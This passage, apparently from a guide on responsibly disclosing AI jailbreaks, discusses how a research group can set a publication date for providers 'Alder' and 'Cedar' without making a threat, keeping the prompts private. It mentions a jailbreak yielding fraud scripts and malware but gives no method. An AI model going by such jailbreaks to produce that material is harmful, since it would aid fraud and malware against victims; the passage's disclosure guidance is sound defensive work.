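### Is a fixed date a threat?

A provider may reasonably feel threatened when a stranger emails it a publication date, since the date is there partly to create pressure. But someone making a threat normally offers to spare the victim in return for something, and a group that words its disclosure date well makes no such offer. It asks for no money or favors and gives every provider the same date. It will also publish whether or not a provider fixes the jailbreak, and will describe Alder's conduct along with Cedar's.

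Telling the provider "Unless you fix this by 30 May, we will publish" sounds like an ultimatum. It is better to say that the group plans to publish a general description on 30 May, that the prompts will stay private, and that it will consider a later date if the provider explains what it is doing. It also helps to link to a policy the group posted on its website before it found the jailbreak, because this shows that the group didn't invent the date for this provider. Householder and colleagues recommend declaring a policy in advance because it reduces uncertainty. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* advises companies to presume that people who take the trouble to report a flaw mean well.

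These courtesies reduce the pressure on a provider to respond. A provider that knows the prompts will stay private has less to fear from day 90, and one that cares little about its reputation may decide to wait. The group could put more pressure on Cedar by threatening to release everything, but the people most likely to suffer from a release would be the targets of the fraud scripts and malware.
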